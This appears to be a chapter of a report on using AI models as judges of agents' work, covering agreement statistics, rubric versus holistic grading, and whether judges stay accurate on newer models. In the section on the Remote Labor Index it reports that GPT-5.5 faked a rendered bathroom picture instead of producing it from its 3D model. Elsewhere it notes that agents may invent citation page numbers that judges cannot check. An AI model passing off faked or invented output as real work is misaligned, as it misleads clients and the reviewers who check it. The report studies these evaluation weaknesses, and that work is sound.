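probability that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If q is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If q is 0.5, the judge's verdicts are random and have no effect on the scores. When judges differ in quality, the better ones have more influence.

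If A should beat B 80% of the time and the judge's quality is 0.9, the judge will pick A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of comparisons. The ordinary model would use the 74% directly and put A 182 Elo points ahead. Crowd-BT recovers the 80% and puts A 241 points ahead. The correction can therefore widen the gaps between models without changing their order, and Artificial Analysis found that its rankings stayed largely the same when it adopted the method.

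Artificial Analysis estimates quality from past verdicts, separately for analysis and presentation. The rubric part doesn't need this correction, because a program compares the results. But Crowd-BT can estimate a judge's quality without any expert verdicts, by measuring how well the judge's choices fit the ranking derived from all the choices. If every judge prefers attractive charts to correct figures, Crowd-BT will count attractive charts as a strength and rate the judges highly.

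Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest GDPval-AA score, at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so there is no clear leader. Every comparison is between two models, so a high score doesn't mean a client would accept the work.

### Judges that investigate

The panel's judges work from converted text and images, so unlike an agent judge, they can't run a program to see whether it crashes or change a number in a workbook to see whether the totals update.

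An early example is the system in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which reviewed the work of coding agents on 55 software tasks with a total of 365 requirements. For each requirement, the judge does the following:

1. It finds the relevant files in the agent's work.
2. It reads them, and searches the record of the agent's actions for further evidence.
3. It decides whether the agent has met the requirement.

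An agent judge and three human experts reviewed the same work. The experts took 86.5 hours, about 58 on their individual verdicts and 28.5 debating their disagreements until they reached a consensus, and cost $1,297.50. The agent judge took about two hours and cost $30.58. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agent research, reports that the agent judge matched human verdicts about 90% of the time, while ordinary model judges typically manage 60% to 70%.

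The experts' cost works out at $15 an hour, which is very low for skilled programmers, so the saving could be larger in practice. But they spent a third of their time on the debate, which most reviews would skip, so it could also be smaller.

*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), another survey, reports that the agent judge was closer to the experts' consensus than any individual expert. But the experts deliberately worked from minimal instructions in the first round, to imitate how people usually review. With clearer instructions, they might have made fewer mistakes and come closer to the consensus.

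Later agent judges, such as the BankerToolBench judge that Xu and colleagues describe, can also run code. Another refinement is to start a separate session for each criterion, so that a judge doesn't lose track of one while checking another. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that separate sessions matter much more for coding records than for research reports.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow written procedures in 842 tasks, such as repairing a flawed bibliography. Its judge is an ordinary coding agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The judge inspects both the finished files and the record of the agent's steps, then marks each criterion as met or unmet.

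Li and colleagues compared this judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 941 decisions about Claude Opus 4.8's work in 50 tasks. The two agreed on about 96% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. When the judge marked the work a second time, it disagreed with its own earlier verdicts on 3.3% of decisions, almost as often as it disagreed with the human ones. Under all-pass grading, Opus with the written procedure passed 54% of the tasks according to the human verdicts, and 52% and 56% according to the judge's two runs.

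This is some of the best evidence for model judges, but it comes from a small sample of one agent's work. GPT-5.5 had also drafted the criteria, which two experts then revised, so it may have been unusually good at interpreting them. Li and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on these decisions, so we can't tell whether a second person would have done better.

A judge model from another company, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also marked three agents' work on the same 50 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent's deliverables met every criterion.

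| Agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 8% |

The two judges ranked the agents in the same order, so someone choosing between agents could have used either. But they must have given different verdicts on at least 11 of Opus's 50 tasks, so the choice of judge would matter to someone deciding which deliverables to accept. Opus's scores were much closer under partial credit (82.2% and 78.0%), so a fairly small difference in strictness on individual criteria became a large difference in scores under all-pass grading.

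The human pass rate of 54% suggests that Sonnet was too strict, at least with Opus's work. So evidence that one model judges well doesn't show that another will, even with the same rubric.

### Comparing a model with a second reviewer

A study can test the argument for replacing people only if it reports how often the model agrees with a person and how often two people agree on the same work. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its 58 tasks come from design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Kubernetes. An agent has to find the flaws in the first draft of a proposal and suggest changes. The rubric lists the flaws and changes that the project's experts settled on when they discussed the draft in public.

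GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each check every criterion three times, and the median of their nine verdicts is the final one. To test these judges, two people independently marked 28 of the agents' responses on a total of 852 criteria. The two people agreed on 89.6% of the criteria. On average, a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time.

Combining all nine verdicts raised the agreement to 92.4% with one person and 89.7% with the other, or about 91% on average. If the two people were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 94.5% of the time, which is also how often a perfect judge would agree with each of them. By that estimate, combining nine verdicts closed only about a quarter of the gap between a single verdict and a perfect judge. The models seem to make many of the same mistakes, so adding more models has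 limited value.

Several smaller studies make the same comparison. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, tested a GPT-5.4 judge on 72 parts of its rubrics, and separately on whether web pages supported 90 of the agents' claims. *ClawTrack* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and three people score individual steps in agents' work. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash and two people decided whether an agent's run had tested a particular instruction. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) compared a model-based judge with developers who had assessed automatic bug fixes.

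| Source | What they judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An LLM-as-Judge Metric* | Bug fixes | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| *EverydayBench* | 72 rubric components | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| *SLR-Eval* | 852 criteria for software designs | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| *EverydayBench* | Whether sources support 90 claims | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| *ClawTrack* | 200 scores for agents' steps | 0.87 | 0.85 |
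| *Skill Coverage* | 359 pairs of instructions and runs | 0.96 | 0.77 |

When people often disagree with each other, the models mostly match a person's verdict about as often as a second person would. When people nearly always agree, the models tend to do worse. This may be partly a statistical effect, since no judge can match two people who disagree, and a mediocre judge may therefore look as good as a second person. When people agree almost perfectly, any mistake by the model is easy to see. A model that matches human agreement on a vague question may still be a worse judge than the people it would replace.

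The *ClawTrack* result doesn't fit this pattern, but the comparison favours the model because it measures agreement with the average of three people's scores, which varies less than any one person's. The judges also differ between studies, and a stronger model might have done better than DeepSeek V4 Flash. The samples are too small to settle the matter. In *EverydayBench*, the 72 rubric components came from only 16 tasks, so a real gap of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed.

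*An LLM-as-Judge Metric* also found that people did substantially better than models at a different job, judging summaries of code. So a model that can replace a second reviewer for one kind of work may be unable to do so for another.

### Marking against a list and finding the faults

As far as their designs are clear, all but one of these judges had a fairly specific question to answer. In *SLR-Eval*, experienced maintainers had already done the hard part of the review by finding the flaws in each proposal, and the judge only had to decide whether the agent's response mentioned them.

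The agents tested in the benchmark have to find the flaws themselves. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the three judges, scored 0.447, where 1 means finding and fixing everything the experts did. On average, agents identified only 22.8% of omissions, the most common kind of flaw, and they did worst on questions about a proposal's scope, rationale and high-level design decisions. They were better at spotting ambiguities and contradictions in what the proposal stated.

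This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to review work without a rubric. A market report can also have an omission, such as a missing estimate of how many vans will sell, and the reviewer has to notice it without a prompt. The comparison with the maintainers is somewhat harsh, though, because an average discussion involved 15 reviewers and 94 comments, and Hamblin and colleagues don't report how many of the flaws a single maintainer would have found alone.

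### A formal test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the argument for replacing people into a statistical test. At least three people and the model label the same items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Anna, and treat the others' labels as the reference.
2. On each item, check whether Anna's label or the model's is closer to the reference. If they are equally close, both get credit.
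3. Calculate the share of items on which the model gets credit, and the share on which Anna does.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than Anna's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon).
5. Repeat the process with each of the other people left out. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of them.

The margin is there because a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so a user might accept slightly worse labels from it. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more.

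The test has two advantages over comparing average agreement rates. It accounts for sample size, so a model is less likely to pass by luck on a few items. It also compares the model with each person separately, so a model that does better than one careless reviewer but clearly worse than two careful ones would fail.

But the choice of margin can decide the result. In *Skill Coverage*, the two people disagreed on 7 of 359 cases, while the model disagreed with the human labels on 41, nearly six times as many. The gap in agreement is about 0.095, well within a margin of 0.2. If a third person had labeled the cases with similar results, the model would probably have passed. Whether it should pass depends on the consequences of a wrong label, which the formula doesn't account for and the user has to judge.

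*SLR-Eval* had only two human reviewers, too few to run the test on its data. Even with more reviewers, a pass would mean only that the model can apply those reviewers' standard, which may be wrong.

### Checking citations without the sources

AA-Briefcase shows how a model judge can end up checking form when the client needs it to check substance. Its rubrics are partly meant to check whether an agent used the right evidence from the project's source files, but the judges see only the task, the criterion and the deliverable. Artificial Analysis tells them not to fail a citation because they can't open the source, and to assess instead whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed".

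Suppose an agent on such a project writes that Polish haulage firms bought 3,100 refrigerated vans last year, and cites page 14 of an industry report in the project folder. The citation names a document and a page, so it meets all three conditions. The judge has no way of noticing if page 14 actually gives the number of trailers, or if the agent invented the page number.

The instruction is sensible given what the judges can see. Without it, a judge might fail every citation it couldn't verify, including the correct ones. The rubric's author has also read the sources and can put the right figure in a criterion, so that the judge can catch a wrong one. Artificial Analysis also relies on such criteria in its version of *GDP.pdf*, where the judge checks answers about long documents without seeing the documents. But nobody can write a criterion for every figure that an agent might misquote or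 make up.

So the objection applies to the information these judges receive, and a human reviewer without the source files would have the same problem. GDPval-AA's judges do get the reference files. In *EverydayBench*, the judge checks agents' claims against the web pages they cite, although it agreed with people less closely than people agreed with each other. Including every source is harder in AA-Briefcase, whose projects together contain thousands of files.

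Artificial Analysis uses a more thorough check on *Harvey LAB-AA*, its benchmark of 120 legal tasks, where a deliverable gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination. All three judges on the panel mark every criterion. Separately, a model compares each deliverable with the case documents and lists statements that may be false, quoting the evidence. It looks for claims that contradict the documents, material attributed to documents that don't contain it, and specific claims about the case that have no basis in the record. A second check then upholds or dismisses each item on the list.

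The company added this check after studies by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, found that invented material was a major reason legal experts preferred one thorough answer to another. The check would catch the misquoted page 14. It doesn't cover citations to statutes or case law, so a memo can misstate the law and still pass.

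## Do qualified people agree, and what does disagreement mean?

Researchers usually test model judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. When experts often disagree with each other, even a mediocre model can look as good as a second expert. Supporters of model judges may conclude that the second expert isn't worth paying for, while supporters of rubrics tend to blame the disagreement on the lack of a written standard. Someone who prefers to judge work as a whole might reply that two good experts can want different things from the same piece of work without either being wrong.

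### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific conferences faced this question before AI agents existed. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses expert volunteers to choose which papers to accept. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they tested this process when they chaired the conference in 2014.

They randomly chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two committees. They had split the reviewers between the committees at random, but assigned the senior reviewers by hand so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Each committee normally assigned at least three reviewers to a paper, and authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers.

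| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rates, would have disagreed on 39%, so kappa is 0.33. Cortes had predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, but many researchers were surprised that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That figure is rough because the committees accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true overlap between two committees' choices could be from 38% to a little over 60%.

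In 2021, when NeurIPS was about five times as large, it repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. That gives a kappa of about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed with different committees. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

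Two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, so agreement alone doesn't show that reviewers judge quality well. Cortes and Lawrence therefore also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers in the seven years since the conference. They found no detectable correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but real one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best ones.

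Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. But if reviews of agents' work followed a similar pattern, experts would agree fairly well while agents make obvious mistakes, and less well once most of the work is competent.

### What GDPval's 70.8% means

On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and the automated grader. Guessing would score 50% if there were no ties and each side won equally often, but the half credit for pairs with a single tie raises that figure. Suppose that wins, losses and ties are equally common. Of the nine possible pairs of verdicts, three match and score 1, four include a single tie and score 0.5, and two are opposites and score 0. The average is 5/9, or 55.6%. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa then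 gives:

- **two experts:** (0.708 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.34
- **expert and automated grader:** (0.657 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.23

These figures are only an illustration, because the real mix of verdicts was different and varied by model. GPT-4o, for example, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If it lost all the others, two people guessing at those rates would agree 78% of the time. We may therefore learn little about the experts from high agreement on a weak model's work.

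Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable here because their scores are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. But linearly weighted kappa gives partial credit when two verdicts are close. *EverydayBench* uses it for verdicts on whether a web page supports a claim fully, partly or not at all. On GDPval's three scores, it would give the same partial credit as the researchers' own measure. To correct the 70.8% properly for chance agreement, the researchers would only need to add how often each expert chose each verdict.

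The average also combines mild and serious disagreements. A score of 70.8% could mean that 29% of pairs of experts contradicted each other outright, or that in 58% of pairs one expert called a tie and the other didn't. Outright contradictions seem to be fairly common, since the experts who re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost preferred its work in 23% of them.

### What the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% means

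Agreement looks much better in the Remote Labor Index, where reviewers gave the same accept-or-reject verdict 94.4% of the time. But they rejected nearly everything, so kappa depends heavily on how often each reviewer accepted work. Mazeika and colleagues report acceptance rates after majority voting, but not for individual reviewers. The table shows the kappa that 94.4% agreement would give for two reviewers who accept work equally often.

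| Each reviewer accepts | Both accept | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 0% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 15.8% | 13.0% | 73.4% | 0.79 |

If each reviewer accepts 2.8% of the work, they can agree 94.4% of the time without ever accepting the same deliverable.

The published automation rates narrow the range. They average 1.75% for the six agents in the paper, and a deliverable counted as successful if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. If all three accepted every successful deliverable, any two of them both accepted 1.75% of the work. If exactly two accepted each one, a given pair both accepted a third of the successful deliverables, or about 0.6% of the work. In either case, each reviewer in the pair also accepted 2.8% of the work that the other rejected. Individual reviewers therefore accepted between 3.4% and 4.6% of the work, which puts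 kappa between about 0.14 and 0.36.

This estimate assumes that the 94.4% comes from a similar mix of deliverables. Kappa could be higher if Mazeika and colleagues overturned many acceptances when they rechecked them. But at these rates, a judge that rejected everything without reading it would agree with a typical reviewer more than 95% of the time, more often than two reviewers agreed with each other.

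Mazeika and colleagues also kept revising the reviewers' instructions and checking the quality of their reviews until agreement on a random sample of projects reached at least 85%. Training reviewers this way is sensible, but the 94.4% agreement reached with the final instructions measures how consistently people can apply one team's idea of a reasonable client. Real clients, who have had no such training, might agree less.

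Acceptances are no longer so rare. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2026 that Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects. It gave no new figure for agreement, and the Scale Labs leaderboard still showed 94.4% in July. If agreement on Fable 5's work were also 94.4%, kappa would be about 0.79, which would be very good. Someone would have to measure agreement again to know, because Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the work improved.

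Reviewers compared deliverables from two agents and either preferred one or declared a tie. Their verdicts matched 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases, so Mazeika and colleagues conclude that reviewers nearly always agree on which is better. The low rate may reflect agreement, but it could also result from frequent ties. If reviewers chose at random, with a 60% chance of a tie and a 20% chance of preferring each deliverable, their verdicts would match in 44% of cases and contradict each other in only 8%. The 5.9% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers declared ties.

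### How a weak standard lets a judge pass

Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. They will agree with each other 68% of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with each reviewer just as often. A perfect judge would agree with each reviewer only 80% of the time, and a model that had learned to copy one reviewer's mistakes could agree with that reviewer more often than that.

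Comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other can be a loose test. In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had GPT-4o judge revisions to eligibility criteria, the rules on who may join a clinical trial. Ten experts rated 160 revisions on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement between experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.531 to 0.823. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.694. Because this falls within the experts' range, Ro and Abbasi-Asl conclude that GPT-4o was not measurably worse than a representative expert, but a judge with a kappa of 0.54 would also have passed.

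GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was only 0.29 on the simpler question of whether a revision was acceptable. Ro and Abbasi-Asl rely on the 0-to-4 scores because this figure is very uncertain and a yes-or-no verdict loses information about partial agreement. But someone deciding whether to use a revision needs a yes-or-no verdict.

A model judge can also agree with people more than they agree with one another. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice agents recover after an interruption, agreement (kappa) was 0.51 between the model judge and people and 0.43 between people. In a second study with different annotators, the figures were 0.41 and 0.40. Each study divided its items among about 30 annotators, so the figures for agreement between people reflect differences among many individuals, while the model applied the same standard to every item. That consistency alone can explain the model's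 small advantage, even if its standard is no better than a careful person's.

### Averaging away mistakes

Some disagreement is noise. One reviewer is tired, another misses a footnote, and a third would have given a different score the next morning. If reviewers share a standard and their errors are independent, averaging their scores cancels out part of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers when a single reviewer's reliability is r:

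reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.40, three reviewers reach 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. Each further reviewer adds less.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

GDPval's experts took 109 minutes for a first review. At that rate, 14 reviews would take about 25 hours. The average task took a professional under seven hours, so nobody would review an ordinary deliverable 14 times. It could still make sense for a benchmark, because other people can use the results to test many judges.

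The formula can also estimate one rater's reliability from the reliability of an average. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three annotators rated how faithfully an AI system had reconstructed human researchers' work. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.72, which implies about 0.46 for one annotator. On the scale Koo and Li suggest, 0.72 is moderate and 0.46 is poor. The 0.72 applies to anyone using the average as a reference, but a client who will hear from a single reviewer faces the 0.46. Both numbers are rough because the study used only 20 examples.

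NeurIPS shows that averaging can help less than the formula predicts. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's usual generosity or harshness + the reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances were 1.28 for agreed quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for the reviewer's own view. After a correction for generosity, a single reviewer's reliability is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. The averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.55 as consistent with their model because it is close to 0.50, but 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two single reviewers.

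A possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved their scores closer together. Their scores would then look more reliable than they were, because a persuasive reviewer's mistake could shift everyone's scores, and averaging them wouldn't remove the shared error.

A majority vote can hide a problem that only one reviewer noticed. Suppose two reviewers accept a set of building plans and a third notices that the staircase ends half a metre below the upper floor. A majority vote would accept the plans. Someone should measure the staircase instead, because the third reviewer's claim is easy to check.

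Averaging scores can also hide differences in what reviewers need. The van maker's sales director might give the market report nine out of ten for its list of likely customers, while the finance director gives it three because it doesn't estimate the cost of the office. The average, six, doesn't reflect how well the report meets either director's needs. Asking more sales and finance directors would make the average more precise, but it would depend mostly on how many of each took part.

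### When more than one verdict is defensible

Most tests of model judges assume that every item has one correct verdict, often called a gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when it doesn't. They identify three reasons why people's verdicts vary. People may interpret the question differently, make careless errors, or consider several answers reasonable but have to choose one. They express this as:

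O = F(Eθ)

Here θ (theta) is the share of people who would endorse each possible set of answers, such as "accept", "reject" or "either", after careful thought. E contains the chances of careless errors, F contains the chances of choosing each answer from a set, and O is the mix of verdicts that researchers see.

Suppose 100 people review the market report and make no careless errors. Forty think only acceptance is reasonable, 20 think only rejection is, and 40 think either is. If the last 40 decide by coin toss and split evenly, researchers see 60 acceptances and 40 rejections. If they all reject the report to be safe, researchers see 40 acceptances and 60 rejections. A model judge that accepts the report would appear to agree with most reviewers in the first case and disagree with most in the second, although 80 of the 100 consider acceptance reasonable in both.

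Guerdan and colleagues tested this problem with five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. Toxic comments are very different from workbooks and building plans, so the loss may be larger or smaller for agents' work. But reviewers of that work could easily try the remedy, either by marking every verdict they consider reasonable or by choosing "maybe" whenever they could defend both accepting and rejecting.

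*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI handles disagreement among experts when it builds model judges. If experts keep disagreeing about how to apply a standard, the company takes this as a sign that the definition or rating scale is unclear, and revises it. If reasonable experts still disagree at a deeper level, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group discusses the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

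The vote gives the model a single label to learn from. But a five-to-four decision then looks the same as a unanimous one, and a judge that agrees with the minority counts as wrong. A benchmark could instead follow the German law examiners' rule on defensible answers, and count a judge as wrong only when few experts would defend its verdict.

### Telling mistakes from differences in standards

The most direct way to tell whether disagreement comes from personal standards or noise is to have the same person review the same work twice, far enough apart to forget the first verdict. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.40, and one reviewer's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.80. Then about 40% of the variation comes from a standard the reviewers share, another 40% from stable personal standards, and 20% from noise. If the repeat correlation were only 0.45, personal standards would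 explain about 5% and noise 55%, and hiring more reviewers would be a good remedy.

Cortes and Lawrence couldn't make this calculation because each reviewer scored a paper only once. Their estimate that half of the variation is "subjective" therefore includes both considered opinions and careless errors. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't report repeat reviews either. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. This is fairly close to a repeat review, but it doesn't show whether any individual changed their mind.

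Discussion can also help explain a disagreement. If a reviewer changes their verdict after a colleague points out a broken formula, the original verdict was a mistake. Reviewers who accept the same facts and still disagree probably have different standards. Shi and colleagues use a version of this for coding agents' work. Two people score each piece of software and write down their reasons. A third then reads the scores and reasons, inspects the software and sets the final grade.

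The written reasons should help the third person see whether a reviewer overlooked a fault. But the third person also sees both human scores, which may pull the final grade towards those scores. That would put a model judge at a disadvantage when researchers compare its score with the final grade. Even so, the model judge agreed with the final grade more often than the average human reviewer did on some criteria, such as how many useful features the software had.

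People may also defer to a senior or more confident colleague. Recording each verdict before the discussion would show who changed their mind, and a separate panel could judge the same work to see whether it reaches the same consensus. The NeurIPS committees discussed their papers at length and still disagreed with each other on about a quarter of them.

Scoring each quality of a piece of work separately can reveal when reviewers disagree because they have different priorities. NeurIPS reviewers had to combine a paper's rigour, clarity, originality and significance into one score, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that some of the disagreement came from weighting these qualities differently. They suggest that reviewers score each quality separately and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores. Two reviewers who both found a paper rigorous but unoriginal would then give it similar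 scores, even if one of them cared more about originality.

With a single deliverable, it may be quicker to ask the client. If two reviewers disagree about the market report because only one of them thinks the van maker has already decided to open the office, a phone call will settle it.

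## Do model judges stay accurate on newer and stronger models?

Researchers can check a model judge against human reviewers only on work that already exists. Developers then use the judge on the work of later models, which nobody has reviewed yet.

Better models make different mistakes, so a judge that did well in the original test may do worse later. An older agent might have left demand out of the van maker's market report, which almost any judge would notice. A newer agent might include a convincing section on demand but count leased vans as purchases. The judge has to open the source and read the definitions to catch that.

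### A judge tuned on four earlier models

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety tested whether an agent judge for the Remote Labor Index stays accurate on newer and stronger models. The judge opens the agent's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the agent's work.

People had accepted 3.3% of the work of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. The researchers adjusted a single threshold so that the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge on the work of two newer models without changing the threshold.

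| Model | People accepted | Judge accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. Converted to counts out of the benchmark's 240 projects, the percentages show that the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 45 and people accepted 20. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 deliverables the judge accepted from GPT-5.5, and at least 25 of the 45 from Opus 4.8. If the human verdicts are correct, more than half of the judge's acceptances were false passes.

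The false-pass rate must also have risen. The judge accepted only about 3% of all the earlier models' work, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the work that people rejected. It accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's rejected work and at least 11% of Opus 4.8's.

Some of the judge's weakness may have already existed on the earlier models, because a judge can accept the same share of work as people without accepting the same deliverables. If the judge saw all 240 projects for each earlier model, people had accepted only about 32 of the 960 deliverables, and the judge could have matched that 3.3% rate by accepting 32 different ones.

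The Center for AI Safety argues that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. A judge has to open files in professional software, operate it competently and think like a client. Agents are still weakest at using such software. For example, a judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't discover that GPT-5.5 faked its bathroom picture instead of making it from the 3D model it delivered.

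The judge hadn't changed, but it may have become too generous because newer models make fewer of the faults it can detect. Suppose a judge notices only faults that are visible in a screenshot, while people also notice hidden ones. Of 100 deliverables from an older model, 96 have a visible fault, one has only a hidden fault and three are sound, so the judge accepts four and people accept three. Of 100 from a newer model, 81 have a visible fault, 11 have only a hidden fault and eight are sound, so the judge accepts 19 and people accept eight.

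The newer models' set-up may also have contributed to the inflation. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. If the critic and the judge overlook the same faults, this loop would remove the faults the judge can detect and leave the others. The test therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of the extra AI review.

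### Marking German law exams

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had more success in *BenGER* with a model judge that grades written solutions to German legal cases. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the case, a reference solution and the answer, and gives up to 100 points across ten criteria. An answer needs 50 points to pass.

The researchers tested the judge on 45 solutions to 15 cases. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing where it came from. Their highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

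On the 30 solutions that people had written or co-written, the judge's mark was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average, enough to fail an answer that they would have given 60. These errors cancelled out, so the judge's average mark across all 30 was only 0.01 points below the reviewers'. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with theirs, and kappa for pass-or-fail verdicts was 0.60.

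The judge agreed less closely with the reviewers on the 15 solutions that models had written. The correlation fell to 0.64 and kappa to 0.40, although the judge's average was still within half a point of the reviewers'. The reviewers agreed with each other about as well on these solutions as on the ones people had written unaided (intraclass correlations of 0.69 and 0.71), so the drop probably didn't happen because the models' work was harder to mark consistently. With only 15 solutions, though, the drop could be due to chance.

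Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test on six judges, with a margin of 0.15. A judge passed if it could replace at least three of the five reviewers. The table shows how many reviewers each judge could replace, and how far its average mark was above or below the reviewers' average.

| Judge | Reviewers it could replace: human or co-written work | Reviewers it could replace: model-written work | Difference in points: human or co-written work | Difference in points: model-written work |
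|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two judges passed the test on the human and co-written solutions, and none passed it on the model-written ones. This is weak evidence, because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, and a judge needs a very clear advantage to pass on so few. Even the two passes could be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 mini also agreed with the other reviewers at least as closely as the person it would replace did on 62% of the human and co-written solutions and only 41% of the model-written ones, a drop that the difficulty of passing the test doesn't fully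 explain.

The differences in points are more worrying. By the reviewers' standard, five of the six judges were more generous to models than to people. Gemini's difference was the largest, at about 11 points, and the only one unlikely to be due to chance.

*BenGER* shows that a judge's accuracy on one kind of author may not carry over to another. A company that had tested Gemini on its employees' reports would have had little warning of an 18-point error on an agent's reports. But the paper compares human and co-written work with model-written work, not old models with new ones, so it doesn't show that judges get worse with each release.

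### Order, length and self-preference

Early studies found that model judges often preferred the first answer they saw, or the longer one. Zheng and colleagues described both problems in 2023, using judges that are now several generations old. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists sensitivity to answer order among judges' systematic errors, but few recent studies measure how large the effect is.

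*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether 13 models gave stable verdicts on pairs of answers, and whether those verdicts formed a consistent ranking. Both kinds of inconsistency roughly tripled when the answers were close in quality. Every model did worse on these close comparisons, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most consistent. Such comparisons are likely to become more common as the leading models all get good at the same tasks.

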